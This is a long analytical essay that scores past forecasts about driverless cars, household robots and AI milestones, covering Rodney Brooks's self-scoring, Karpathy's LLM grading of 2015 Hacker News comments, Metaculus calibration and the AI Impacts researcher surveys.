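In the Hacker News thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a commenter called bhelkey accused him of "heavy handed rules lawyering". Waymo had reported driving about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024, and bhelkey took a disengagement to mean any time a human stepped in. Another commenter, strange_quark, replied that a disengagement is a full return to manual control, so the figure leaves out remote advice. Bhelkey then conceded that a car needing help every 10 to 20 minutes wouldn't be self-driving.

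Brooks describes this human help in more detail in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from mid-2026. Waymo has customer agents whom passengers can call and remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right. It also uses gig workers to shut doors left open. He thinks the help also matters commercially, because driverless taxis were supposed to save labor costs.

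In January he wrote that remote staff were believed to step in every few miles. Newer figures suggest that they step in far less often. Hubbard (2026) reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles, in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. At 20 miles an hour, that is one stop every ten hours, which easily passes bhelkey's test. The figure may leave out advice given to moving cars.

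Brooks's later scoring of his own predictions is a stronger argument against him. For the prediction about 50 cities, he decided in mid-2026 to count services "where a remote human operator can intervene", though not ones with a safety driver. That rule is sensible, but under it his 2032 prediction is wrong by eight years. A forecaster can tighten or loosen a definition, but should use the same one for both questions.

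Bhelkey's second complaint was about home robots. Small four-legged robots can already scramble through a cluttered room, but Brooks excluded them because they are unsafe around children and can't do anything useful once they get there. Neither condition was in the 2018 text. Brooks still has the better case here, because he predicted a robot that could "navigate around" a home with its clutter, and as another commenter pointed out, these machines just charge through it.

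### Marking the future early

In the same mid-2026 post, Brooks marked seven predictions with dates from 2026 to 2028 before those dates had passed. He did this because he thought the outcomes were already certain and he was retiring his long tables, since few of the remaining dates fall before the 2030s. He marked himself as too optimistic on one prediction, weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026. He marked the other six, which all say that something won't happen before 2027 or 2028, as correct.

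This is reasonable for robots that help the elderly, since Brooks knows of no solid demonstration of even one of the tasks. It is a little riskier for taxis in 50 cities. Brooks expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and thought it could not then grow fivefold in a year. It reached 15, so it needs to slightly more than triple to reach 50. City limits could also affect the count, because the Phoenix suburbs of Mesa and Chandler are among the 100 biggest US cities. Brooks will probably be right, but the prediction stays open until 2028.

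One of Brooks's newer forecasts already looks doubtful. In 2025 he predicted that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would matter to the success of self-driving cars in the United States over the next decade, and in January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". A Hacker News commenter objected that people had already seen empty Teslas driving around Austin. Nine months later those cars were covering more than 400,000 miles a week there. Brooks was right to distrust Musk's dates, but he seems to have let that distrust determine his view of whether Tesla would ever succeed.

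### Humanoids and home robots

Companies now make promises about humanoid robots like those made about driverless cars a decade ago. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of US households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. Brooks wrote that at the start of 2026, companies planned to put robots into homes with a person operating them remotely. The robots ran for minutes on a battery and needed help to get up after a fall. The dancing and somersaults in company videos are routines practiced for one floor.

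Brooks has a commercial stake in the question, because he runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots. But he built his first humanoid in the 1990s, and he shows a slide from 1998 with nearly the same sales pitch that humanoid companies use today. Some of those companies agree with him. In December 2025 the founder of Weave Robotics told the *Wall Street Journal* that the technology wasn't yet good enough for the idea, and compared humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer.

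The "ubiquitous and reliable" household robots that Kurzweil predicted are seven years overdue. The promise for 2030 could still be met, but Brooks says that no technology has ever spread anywhere near that fast. He predicts that robot hands in actual use will still be "pathetic" compared with human ones after 2036.

### Why a working demonstration isn't a service

On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from staff. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so cars blocked intersections while they waited. The confirmation step had worked during smaller outages, and a demonstration with one car would not have exposed the problem.

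Rare situations like this one keep turning up in large fleets. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame. California banned the company from the state's freeways starting November 11. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market, although the order covered only California. It was the second halt of the year. Unlike one person's bad driving, a single software flaw can stop a whole fleet, because every car runs the same software.

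When a driver causes a crash, the driver or an insurer usually pays, but when a driverless car causes one, the company is responsible. In 2023 a taxi from Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Cruise had been the leader until then, but GM suspended its service that year and closed it in December 2024.

Waymo also has to pay for vehicles, depots, chargers and cleaners when it expands to another city, whereas a chatbot company can serve that city without building anything there. A Hacker News commenter said Waymo's Jaguars cost over $150,000 each and its newer model reportedly costs $75,000. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong. Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California that quarter were driven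 without a passenger.

Driverless car services also expand slowly, one place at a time. Waymo tests on closed courses, then on local roads, and then admits a limited number of riders before opening to everyone. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that its service in San Diego and Tampa began on September 1, 2026, and opened to the general public six weeks later. Waymo also started in Denver in September, where its cars will have to deal with regular snow. Regulators can add conditions at any point. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed national standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

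Growth can be quick once a company gets through all this. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one year to drive the next 10 million. A straight-line forecast from the early trend would have been far too low by 2026.

### Did robots miss by more than software?

The fairest comparison is between two predictions that one person made for the same year, since the same optimism affected both. The pocket computer that Marty Bohen predicted in a 1977 letter came about seven years late, while the robot maid predicted in the same letter is 26 years overdue. Kurzweil's virtual artists were about four years late, and his household robots are already seven years late. These are only two pairs, but in both the robot prediction missed by more, and the gap is still growing.

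Driverless cars don't fit this pattern. Brin was too optimistic by three years, compared with 29 for Simon and Newell's chess prediction, and Brooks was too pessimistic. One likely reason is that driving is physically simpler than housework. As Brooks points out, a car has three main controls, for steering, power and braking, while a humanoid has around 80 joints. Roads also have lanes and signs, and less clutter than homes.

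Part of the difference is that the chess prediction was about capability, while the prediction of "ubiquitous" household robots was about deployment. But household robots are behind on capability too. In mid-2026, Brooks still knew of no laboratory that had shown a robot that could navigate an ordinary cluttered home with steps.

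## What did people on internet forums and open forecasting sites get right?

In December 2015, commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, were often right about how a technology worked and what was holding it back, but they seldom predicted what would happen by a given date. Metaculus, a forecasting site, requires its users to give numbers. On one set of AI questions, their combined forecasts were more accurate than a coin flip but no more accurate than answering 30% every time, and they overestimated how much would happen.

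### A month of old comments

In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's computer vision work, was reading a ten-year-old Hacker News front page. He was grading the comments in his head when he realized that a language model could probably grade them better. *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025) describes the program he then built with Claude Opus 4.5 in about three hours.

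For each day of December 2015, the program downloaded the 30 front-page articles and all their comments. It sent each article with its comments to GPT-5.1, in 930 requests total. GPT-5.1 had to explain what had since happened with the topic, pick the most prescient and most wrong comments, and give individual commenters letter grades. It could also look things up in a browser, according to the project's website, Karpathy's *HN Time Capsule* (2025). The program then averaged each user's grades. The run took about an hour and cost about $58.

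Some of the comments were real forecasts. The top user in Karpathy's *Hall of Fame* (2025), the programmer pcwalton, got an A+ for predicting that JavaScript would remain the main language of web browsers, with the newer WebAssembly handling games and other heavy work. Another user correctly named the satellite company SES as the first big customer for a reused SpaceX rocket. Another expected researchers to use machine learning to search for better machine-learning designs, which later became a field of its own. A user who dismissed Google's driverless cars as smoke and mirrors got a D.

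### An A for explaining

Only about a third of the 25 reasons GPT-5.1 gave for pcwalton's grades concern a claim about the future. Most of the others are praise for explaining something well, such as why C++ programs have security holes. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross, who ranked fourth, got an A for accurately describing how an American general stripped the gun turrets from his bombers in the Second World War. Another highly ranked user got a B for a thread in which GPT-5.1 found "no strong prediction about Figma", a design tool.

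GPT-5.1 also graded predictions that people hadn't made. One user hoped to see Apple's programming language Swift on more platforms and wrote that it "could become" a serious competitor to JavaScript. GPT-5.1 gave him a C-, as if he had said it would. Another user wrote that he didn't enjoy the website Product Hunt and lost marks for underestimating how long the site would last, though he hadn't mentioned that. Readers found these examples by looking for mistakes, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes are.

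When readers complained on Hacker News, Karpathy agreed that the model too readily graded comments that were merely good. He also thought it recognized well-known users and slightly favored some of them. Armstrong and colleagues advised graders to hide the predictor's name for this reason. A program could easily do that, although a model may still recognize a famous commenter's style.

Even a perfect grader would struggle with these comments, because almost none included a probability. The grades also don't account for what other people expected at the time. One user, ranked about 250th, thought he had scored well mostly by assuming that nothing would change, for example that visual programming languages would not become widely used.

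The ranking pulls people with few grades towards the average, but sixth place still went to someone with only three grades. Averages can also hide a mixed record. Luke (2026) had Claude assess several documents about AI risk from before 2015, including a conversation he took part in. Claude's main finding about the conversation was that Eliezer Yudkowsky was both the most wrong and the most prescient participant. Luke hadn't checked the assessments, but if this one is right, an average grade would make Yudkowsky look mediocre, and readers wouldn't learn when to listen to him.

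### OpenAI and a self-driving car

Two of the threads that Karpathy recommends are about AI. The first is about OpenAI's launch on December 11, 2015. According to Karpathy's index for that day, it drew 376 comments, and GPT-5.1 rated it 10 out of 10 for interest in hindsight. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the announcement, which promised a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The announcement set no dates for any achievement and warned that the outcome was uncertain.

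According to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with Musk, its founders had realized by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing, and they agreed that summer that the next step was a for-profit. Anyone who doubted in 2015 that the lab could do without investors was therefore proved right within two years.

One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people were already worried about AI, expected OpenAI to "actually develop software", unlike MIRI, an older research institute. This was correct, but it was a fairly safe prediction about a laboratory founded by software engineers.

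The second thread, on December 16, was about George Hotz, who was famous for unlocking the iPhone and had fitted an Acura with his own self-driving system. Karpathy reports that it drew 447 comments and scored 9 out of 10 for interest. GPT-5.1 gave Hotz's comments in the thread a B. The table shows four claims that Hotz and others made about his project or the technology in the two years after the thread.

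| Claim | Made | Due | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person or small company is "extremely unlikely" to build a deployable autonomous system (Tesla) | 2015 | No date | Hotz's company sells driver assistance that needs supervision | Unscorable |
| Simple highway self-driving is a very cheap option on economy cars (forum user) | January 2016 | January 2021 | Standard on the Honda Civic and Toyota Corolla by 2020 | True |
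| A $1,000 self-driving kit that owners can install (Hotz) | 2016 | 2016 | On sale in 2020 | Late, about 3 years |
| A software update lets cars drive without supervision in some conditions (Hotz) | 2017 | 2022 | No | False, 4 years |

The forum user posted in the MetaFilter thread *George Hotz Is Taking On Google And Tesla By Himself* (2016), where another user had described Hotz's system as a step up from cruise control that would work on highways for a little while, and expected something similar to be standard on new cars within a few years. Both users were right because they predicted a modest product. *Rumoured Google-Ford deal, low-end robocars, Tesla backslide and other news*, a blog post from the week of the Hacker News thread, also cautioned that Hotz hadn't duplicated the work of the big laboratories.

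Hotz predicted much more. The Drive's *Can George Hotz “Win” Self-Driving Cars?* reports that he promised to release the kit by the end of 2016 and said installing it would be no harder than assembling IKEA furniture. He canceled the first version that October after a federal regulator asked about its safety. Fortune (2017) reported that by August 2017 his company had 12 people and over a million miles of driving data. That month he told Reason that within five years he would release an update that would make the cars drive themselves.

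Tesla's claim can't be scored, but the company gave the best explanation of what would go wrong. Tesla wrote in *Correction to article* (2015), published the same day as the thread, that making a system 99% correct is relatively easy and that the real problem is getting to 99.9999%. Fixing the remaining errors, it said, takes enormous resources and millions of miles on very different roads. Musk announced dates over the next decade that ignored this argument.

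### People who graded themselves

Some forum users write their predictions down and grade them later. One LessWrong user published a timeline of the near future in 2022 and gave each item a letter grade in *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025). The table compares some of those grades with the marks used in this report.

| Prediction | Due | Own grade | Mark in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
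| AI regularly fools a random American in a ten-minute Turing test | 2022 | D- | Late, up to 3 years |
| AI matches human experts on MATH, a set of competition problems | 2023 | B+ | Late, about 1 year |
| AI writes a book with a mostly consistent plot from a page of prompting | 2023 | A+ | Late, up to 3 years |
| AI proves an interesting theorem with minimal prompting | 2023 | D+ | Late, up to 3 years |
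| A lawsuit over AI trained on artists' work makes the news | 2023 | A+ | True |
| Companies replace many customer-support jobs with AI | 2024 | A+ | True, on the evidence in the post |
| "Misaligned" AI plausibly causes a mass-fatality event | 2025 | D | False, 1 year |

The user concluded that they had expected AI to advance faster than it did. This is true of the first four predictions, which are about capability, but none was off by more than about three years. The user was better at predicting how people would respond to AI, including the lawsuits and teachers and students both using AI to get through online homework.

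Readers made the grading stricter. The user had predicted that someone from the "rationalist" community, which overlaps with LessWrong, would commit a serious crime to stop an AI company's progress. The post gave this an A because members of a group with links to the community had killed people. Readers pointed out that none of the victims worked in AI, and the user cut the grade to D+. Another reader objected to the A+ for the book, since a human author had guided the novella in question over several months. That grade stayed, though the objection seems right. (The timeline also predicted that the sun would rise, which earned an A+ too.)

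In *2025 in AI predictions*, the LessWrong user jessicata evaluated 11 predictions about 2025, made by herself and others. One was correct, one was partly correct and nine were false or probably false. Eight of those nine overestimated what AI could do. For example, someone predicted a score of 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, but the best model reached about 37%. The ninth was her own 2023 prediction that AI would keep failing at simple word puzzles, which reasoning models went on to solve.

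The collection probably makes forum users look too excitable because, as she acknowledges, optimists are overrepresented in it. Her verdicts also depend on how she reads the claims. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. She marked this false "in the relevant sense" and said lines of code were not a relevant measure. A reader replied that lines are a fairly natural way to measure an amount of code, but still thought Amodei was probably wrong.

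Some of the predictions she collected for 2026 have now come due. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought it "very likely" that a data center of at least one gigawatt would be fully operating before mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the largest one at an estimated 946 megawatts in September, counting only the computing equipment. Wildeford's prediction fell short by about 5% on that measure, but it could be true if the gigawatt includes cooling. David Patterson gave "zero chance" that AI able to do all jobs would not arrive by the end of 2026, which is less than a month away. If it doesn't arrive by then, his prediction would receive an infinite penalty under a log score.

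### How Metaculus combines its users' forecasts

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. On a yes-or-no question, users enter a probability and can revise it until the question closes. Metaculus describes its "community prediction" as a time-weighted median, in which recent forecasts count for more. At the time of the dispute over its record, the site also calculated a "Metaculus prediction", which gave more weight to users with good records and then moved the result closer to 0% or 100% to correct for human biases.

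Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, examined the community's record on AI. He used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through the time each question was open, to avoid crediting forecasts made when the answer was already obvious. On 41 resolved questions about whether some development would happen by a certain date, typically less than three months away, the community's Brier score was 0.2027, which is better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

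The community's median probabilities implied that about 17 of the 41 developments would happen, and 11 did. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been only 2.5%. More cautious forecasters, at the 25th percentile, expected about 14, which is much more consistent with the result. Dillon considered the shortfall weak evidence of a bias towards expecting too much, because progress in AI tends to affect many questions at once.

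Some developments failed to happen for mundane reasons. The score on one benchmark didn't improve as expected because apparently nobody had tried to improve it. On another question, researchers had met the technical conditions but hadn't submitted their result to a journal, which the question also required.

### Better than a coin flip?

Metaculus later published its own analysis in reply to a separate claim that the community's AI forecasts were "near chance". It describes Dillon's work as complementary. The claim relied on a Brier score of 0.237 from a small subset of questions. Metaculus used all 64 of its resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and got a better (lower) score of 0.207.

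Metaculus is right that a Brier score of 0.207 is better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by predicting 50% every time. It is also right that even good forecasters score worse on uncertain questions. Someone who correctly gives an event a 40% chance can expect a score of 0.24, barely better than 0.25. Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated community on the same 64 questions and found that it would do worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

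But a coin flip is too easy a baseline. Only about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus end in "yes" (see the first section), so someone who knew that could beat it by answering 30% every time, without reading the questions.

| Forecast | Brier score on Dillon's 41 questions | Brier score on Metaculus's 64 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.203 | 0.207 |
| Metaculus prediction | Not calculated | 0.182 |
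| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 30% | 0.197 | About 0.21, if 30% ended in "yes" |

On Dillon's questions, always answering 30% scores slightly better than the community's forecasts. The gap is too small to mean much, but hundreds of people reading about AI should have beaten a rule that ignores the question. On the larger set, the two probably score about the same. The Metaculus prediction did beat the rule, which suggests that the crowd had useful information and that the simple median lost some of it. The averages in Metaculus's analysis cover the whole time each question was open, including the last days, when the answer may have been clear, so they should look better than Dillon's.

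The evidence for Metaculus is stronger on questions that ask for a number or a date. Metaculus scored 88 of these by treating each forecast as a series of yes-or-no forecasts (will the figure be below 10, below 11, and so on) and averaging their Brier scores. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The Metaculus prediction did worse than the community on these questions, at 0.103, because it pushed forecasts towards the extremes.

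Dillon found overconfidence on the same kind of question. He checked how often the answers to 16 numerical questions fell in the middle half of the community's forecast, the range it considered 50% likely. About eight should have, but only two did. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would do this badly about 1 time in 480. Progress was faster than predicted on eight questions and slower on eight. Both successful forecasts were about the number of papers published on a topic, which usually follows a trend.

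These results are compatible with Metaculus's. The community's forecasts were informative, as Metaculus says, but also overconfident, as Dillon says. For example, a forecaster who gives a range of 40 to 50 when the answer is 60 is overconfident, but is still much closer than someone who thinks anything from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely.

### What a number and a deadline add

Dillon needed the community members' probabilities to check whether they had expected too much. No one can run the same test on Hacker News. A reader of the OpenAI thread could count the enthusiasts and the doubters, but couldn't work out how much either group should have lowered its expectations. Upvotes don't help, because they measure whether readers liked a comment when they saw it.

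A deadline makes it harder to explain away a failed prediction. Hotz's promise had clearly failed by the end of 2016, but the Hacker News user who dismissed Google's cars set no deadline and could have repeated the claim for years. A public record also changes what people are willing to write. One Hacker News user was surprised to appear in Karpathy's ranking because he had tried over the years not to make predictions.

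But someone has to determine what happened. A person who had written many overdue AI questions on Metaculus told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but he still hadn't eighteen months later. The need to settle questions also favors questions with short deadlines and easily checked answers, such as what the next score on a benchmark will be.

Forum comments can cover the larger questions, and they usually give reasons. In 2016, Hotz's customers could have learned from a Metaculus question how likely he was to ship his kit by December 31, but not why a car that drove well in a demonstration might still need a driver ten years later, which Tesla had explained in two sentences.

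## What dates did researchers and the public give for AI milestones?

Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on how many of 32 AI milestones would be reached by early 2023, but much less accurate about which ones. A new group of researchers, asked the same questions in 2022, predicted that some milestones were still years away when AI had already reached them. The best-known polls of the public were about the next fifty years, so hardly any of those answers can be checked yet.

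### Who counted as an expert?

For years, the main evidence on whether experts predict AI better than other people was a collection of 95 public statements about when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala concluded in 2012 that its expert and non-expert predictions were indistinguishable. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 13 of the other 33 (39%).

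Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that Armstrong and Sotala's published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. It did have a column for how each person had arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries. That label seems to have covered both experts who relied on their intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had it. An AI researcher who built a careful model could therefore count as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good each counted as experts for some predictions and non-experts for others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, which Grace could find only because they had shared their data.

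Armstrong then compared the predictors by occupation. The table shows his results. The median dates come from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions and no duplicates. AGI researchers work specifically on artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI.

| Group | Named a date 10 to 25 years away | Named a date over 75 years away | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
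|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

So the groups did differ, although they are tiny. The 13% in the last row is probably one person out of eight.

We can't yet tell from these figures which group is right, because all four median dates are still in the future. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* notes that AGI researchers may expect human-level AI sooner because they know more, or because people who expect it soon choose that field. Even the arrival of human-level AI wouldn't fully settle the question, because all the predictions are about one event and a group could come closest by luck.

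The predictions that have already failed don't help much either. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 of them, with horizons much like those in the whole collection, and inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that failed predictions can't stand in for old predictions in general, because they are mostly short ones that have had time to fail. A 1990 prediction that AI was ten years away had failed by 2012, but a prediction of fifty years could not have failed by then, however bad the reasons for it.

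In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed a group of researchers instead of collecting predictions people had volunteered. According to AI Impacts, he got 63 answers with a median of fifty years. That points to 2022, which looks better than Simon's date of 1980. The median was also more cautious than the six public statements from before 1980 in the collection, all of which gave less than thirty years. But Michie apparently offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so some of the people who chose fifty may have meant thirty.

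### Scoring the 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, reports a survey that is much easier to score. In 2016 they contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people (21%) responded. They asked about human-level AI and 32 narrower milestones, from winning at poker to proving publishable theorems. A milestone counted as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to, so the predictions are about capability, not deployment.

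Some respondents gave the number of years until each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, turned the median answers into probabilities he could score. He did this in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, but subtracted a year because of the definition of "feasible". He therefore needed the chance that researchers had given each milestone at 5.5 years. The answers seldom included that exact point, so he rounded down to the last percentage reached by then. For instance, researchers gave AI a 10% chance of writing a high-scoring school history essay within two years and a 50% chance within seven. Levermore counted this as 10%, although a straight line between the two points would give 38%. If the 10% date was more than 5.5 years away, he rounded up to 10%.

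Levermore judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had made every date 1.5 times as distant (about 0.27) or 1.5 times closer (0.29). He concluded that they had been "in general pretty accurate".

The researchers were accurate about how many milestones would be reached, but giving every milestone a 30% chance would also have scored 0.21. They still had some idea of which milestones were close. Four of the eight that they considered at least 50% likely had been reached, compared with six of the other 24. Levermore thought his rounding had treated the researchers unfairly, but linear interpolation gives a score of 0.22, which is no better.

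The score also depends on some close judgments. Levermore changed his verdicts on two milestones after readers objected, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. In the comments under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, the forum copy of his post, readers also argued about the history essay milestone. One of them had a teacher mark ChatGPT's essay on whaling and the industrial revolution. The teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a solid pass but not the "high grades" that the milestone requires. Levermore still counted the milestone as not reached, though he later thought that GPT-4 could do it. Changing that verdict would raise the score to 0.24, barely better than a coin flip.

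The blogger Scott Alexander was more impressed. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, he compared the researchers' 50% dates with what had happened by 2023 and found the dates too early for six milestones and too late for six. He called this accuracy "mind-boggling".

Alexander's comparison has the problem described in the first section, because in 2023 a milestone dated 2026 could have come early but couldn't yet be late. All six of his early arrivals were dated 2026. A fairer test uses only the 11 milestones whose dates had come by 2023. About half of those should have been feasible on time, and five were, allowing for the one-year rule. The researchers pass this test too, so his praise was mostly deserved.

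The researchers dated fifteen milestones to 2026, and six had arrived by 2023. Two more, reading a text aloud like a voice actor and imitating a particular singer, look feasible now and would bring the total to eight, or about half. These milestones have therefore arrived at least as fast as the researchers expected.

### The 2022 survey

In the summer of 2022, Grace's team put the same questions to researchers at the same two conferences, and 738 responded. Only about 6% had also taken part in 2016. Alexander found that nine milestones came sooner than the new group expected. None could have come later than expected, because the earliest date the group gave was 2024. But eight of the nine came so soon that the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of arriving by then. Well-calibrated forecasters would expect about three such surprises among 32 milestones.

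Three of the nine milestones had happened before anyone answered the survey. The program Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, yet the median respondent expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years. The milestone they expected soonest was beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which AI still hadn't done when Alexander wrote.

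Missing the news about poker is different from making a bad forecast. A computer vision researcher may not follow poker programs, and treating everyone at a conference as an expert on all 32 milestones will produce many answers from people who don't follow the field in question. Some respondents may also have assumed that a question about something AI could already do must mean something harder.

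Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number that sounded right. If a moderately difficult task sounds about six years away whenever people are asked, they will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. The median date became three years later between the two surveys, half the shift expected if respondents had kept giving the same number of years. This explanation makes the 2016 result look partly lucky, because the number that sounded right happened to fit what came next. It doesn't explain why the dates for the hardest mathematics became more than twenty years earlier.

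### Researchers after ChatGPT

Grace's team ran the survey again in October 2023, this time at six publication venues, and got 2,778 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The 2016 survey had given 2061 and the 2022 survey 2060, so the date barely moved in six years and then came forward by 13 years in about 14 months. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz 2022) reports a date of 2060 from a separate survey in late 2019, for machines that could do "every or almost every" human task.

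The 2023 group's forecasts differed much less from the 2022 group's on the narrower milestones. The 2023 group expected 21 of the 32 sooner and 11 later, and the average change was one year. That is a strange reaction to ChatGPT, which had just reached several of the narrow milestones and was less direct evidence of when machines would do everything. Coding agents in 2026 can build a website that takes payments and adapt an existing language model without further human help. The 2023 group had given each of these at least a 50% chance of being possible by 2028.

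The table compares dates from the first two surveys with what happened. The first and third columns of dates come from Alexander, who used the answers of people asked for a year. The second comes from Grace and colleagues' 2017 paper, which combines the answers of people asked for a year with those of people asked for a probability.

| Milestone | 2016 survey, asked for a year | 2016 survey, both wordings | 2022 survey, asked for a year | Reached |
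|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker good enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2020 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2026 | 2024 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 | 2022 |
| High-scoring school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2050 | 2027 | 2025 |
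| Routinely find and prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2059 | 2037 | 2026, in part |
| Novel good enough for the bestseller list | 2046 | 2049 | 2032 | No clear case |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2019 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2021 | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

The largest error was in mathematics. In November 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, about 25 years earlier than the 2016 forecasts. The 2023 group still expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it proved publishable theorems or solved a famous open problem. By mid-2026 AI had proved dozens of specialized theorems, but no AI novel had clearly met the bestseller standard. Armstrong and Sotala had noted in 2012 that mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a major problem,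 because it is hard to predict when an insight will come.

It is debatable whether AI has fully met the theorem milestone, which requires it to routinely come up with theorems as well as prove them. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in judging a forecast. Its writer had predicted in January 2026 that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. A wave of AI proofs later convinced her that she was wrong, but when she looked more closely, she found the result ambiguous. These disputes are over a year or two, while the 2016 researchers' forecasts were off by decades.

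Their dates for laundry and Angry Birds were too early. Levermore had already noticed in 2023 that AI was progressing faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. People who planned around the average date would have been unprepared for both the faster and the slower progress.

### A year or a probability?

Researchers in 2016 who were asked for a year predicted that AI would be able to write a history essay in 2023, which is when it happened. Combining their answers with those of researchers who were asked for a probability gives 2026, three years too late. Levermore and Alexander both scored only the answers from researchers who were asked for a year.

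According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of the respondents get the first version and state how many years it will take until an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half get the second version and state the chance that it will have happened within ten years, twenty years and a longer period. A person with a settled opinion would give matching answers to both, but the 2023 respondents put the 50% date for machines that outperform people at every task 17 years away in the first version and 34 years away in the second.

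The phrasing of the question also affects forecasts for narrow milestones. In 2016, the median answer was ten years when respondents were asked when AI would have an even chance of composing a top-forty song, but 27.5% when respondents were asked for the chance of it happening within ten years. Levermore checked ten milestones and found that asking for a probability gave a later forecast for five, the same one for three and an earlier one for two, so the effect isn't reliable enough to correct for.

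Another change in wording had an even larger effect. In 2016 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2061, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2138. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be hardly any later than the first. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made them think of jobs that are hard to automate. The gap was still about 70 years in 2023.

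Grace and colleagues take these effects as a sign that the researchers aren't accurate forecasters across the board, but add that averaging many noisy guesses can still be useful. The 2016 milestones support both points. A headline such as "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" omits the 2116 date from the same survey.

### What the public expected

Wording also affects the public's answers. When Grace's team tried their questions on paid online workers, again, asking for a probability tended to produce later forecasts. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of very unlikely events.

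In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked American adults what they expected within fifty years. About half (51%) thought computers would create art indistinguishable from human work, and 81% thought patients would receive organs grown to order in a laboratory. Image generators now make pictures that people often mistake for human work, but patients who need a kidney still generally wait for a donor. The deadline is 2064, so neither prediction can be scored yet, but people who thought computers wouldn't create such art within fifty years were wrong within about a decade.

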